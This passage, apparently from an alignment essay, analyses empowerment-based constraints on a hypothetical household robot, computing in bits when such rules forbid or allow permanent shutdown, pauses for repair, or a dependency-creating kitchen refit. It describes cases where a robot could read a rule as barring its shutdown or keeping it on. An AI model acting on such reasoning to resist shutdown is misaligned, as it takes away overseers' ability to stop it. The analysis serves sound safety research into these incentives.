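The rule forbids the AI to carry out a permanent shutdown whenever people are better off with the AI than without it. This holds at every horizon and for any dependence gap above zero, even a tenth of a bit. If the working switch counts as one bit, the rule protects even a useless robot from permanent shutdown, because its owner would lose that bit.

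A robot that values human empowerment can still accept a pause if the pause leads to an improvement. Suppose a robot adds up bits and loses 2 bits at each step it is paused, so a repair that needs a five-step pause loses about 10 bits. If the repair adds a tenth of a bit at every later step, it is worth 9.5 bits at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and 99.5 bits at $\gamma = 0.999$. The robot with the higher $\gamma$ is more far-sighted and may therefore stop for the repair, while the other may not.

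The rule can also leave the robot with no permissible action. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.99$, an owner with both buttons has 7 bits, so the rule requires a total of 700. Leaving both buttons working is worth only 655, because the owner will sometimes use them. Disabling the destroy button is worth 590, and disabling both is worth 500. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints on long-run power may be impossible to satisfy, and this one is impossible to satisfy because the owner might press a button.

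They also mention a constraint that compares future power with power at the start. If the start is the day before the robot arrived, when the owner had 3 bits, the rule requires only 300. Permanent shutdown returns the owner to 3 bits and just passes, however much the robot had been helping. But refitting the kitchen also passes, because the owner has 6 bits while the robot runs. After the refit, the owner would have only 1 bit without the robot, so shutdown would be worth 100 and the rule would forbid it.

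A designer could constrain a different quantity, the power that people would have if the AI stopped now. This resembles Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. If no action may lower that quantity, the robot may not refit the kitchen, but it may always shut down, because stopping doesn't change what the owner can do without it. But ordinary help can also lower it. An owner who never cooks will slowly forget how, so a strict version would forbid the robot from making dinner every night. A floor of 2 bits would allow some forgetting. However, if the owner's power without the robot ever fell below the floor, perhaps because the grocer closed, the robot could interpret the rule as requiring it to stay on until the owner had recovered, unless the designer had exempted shutdown.
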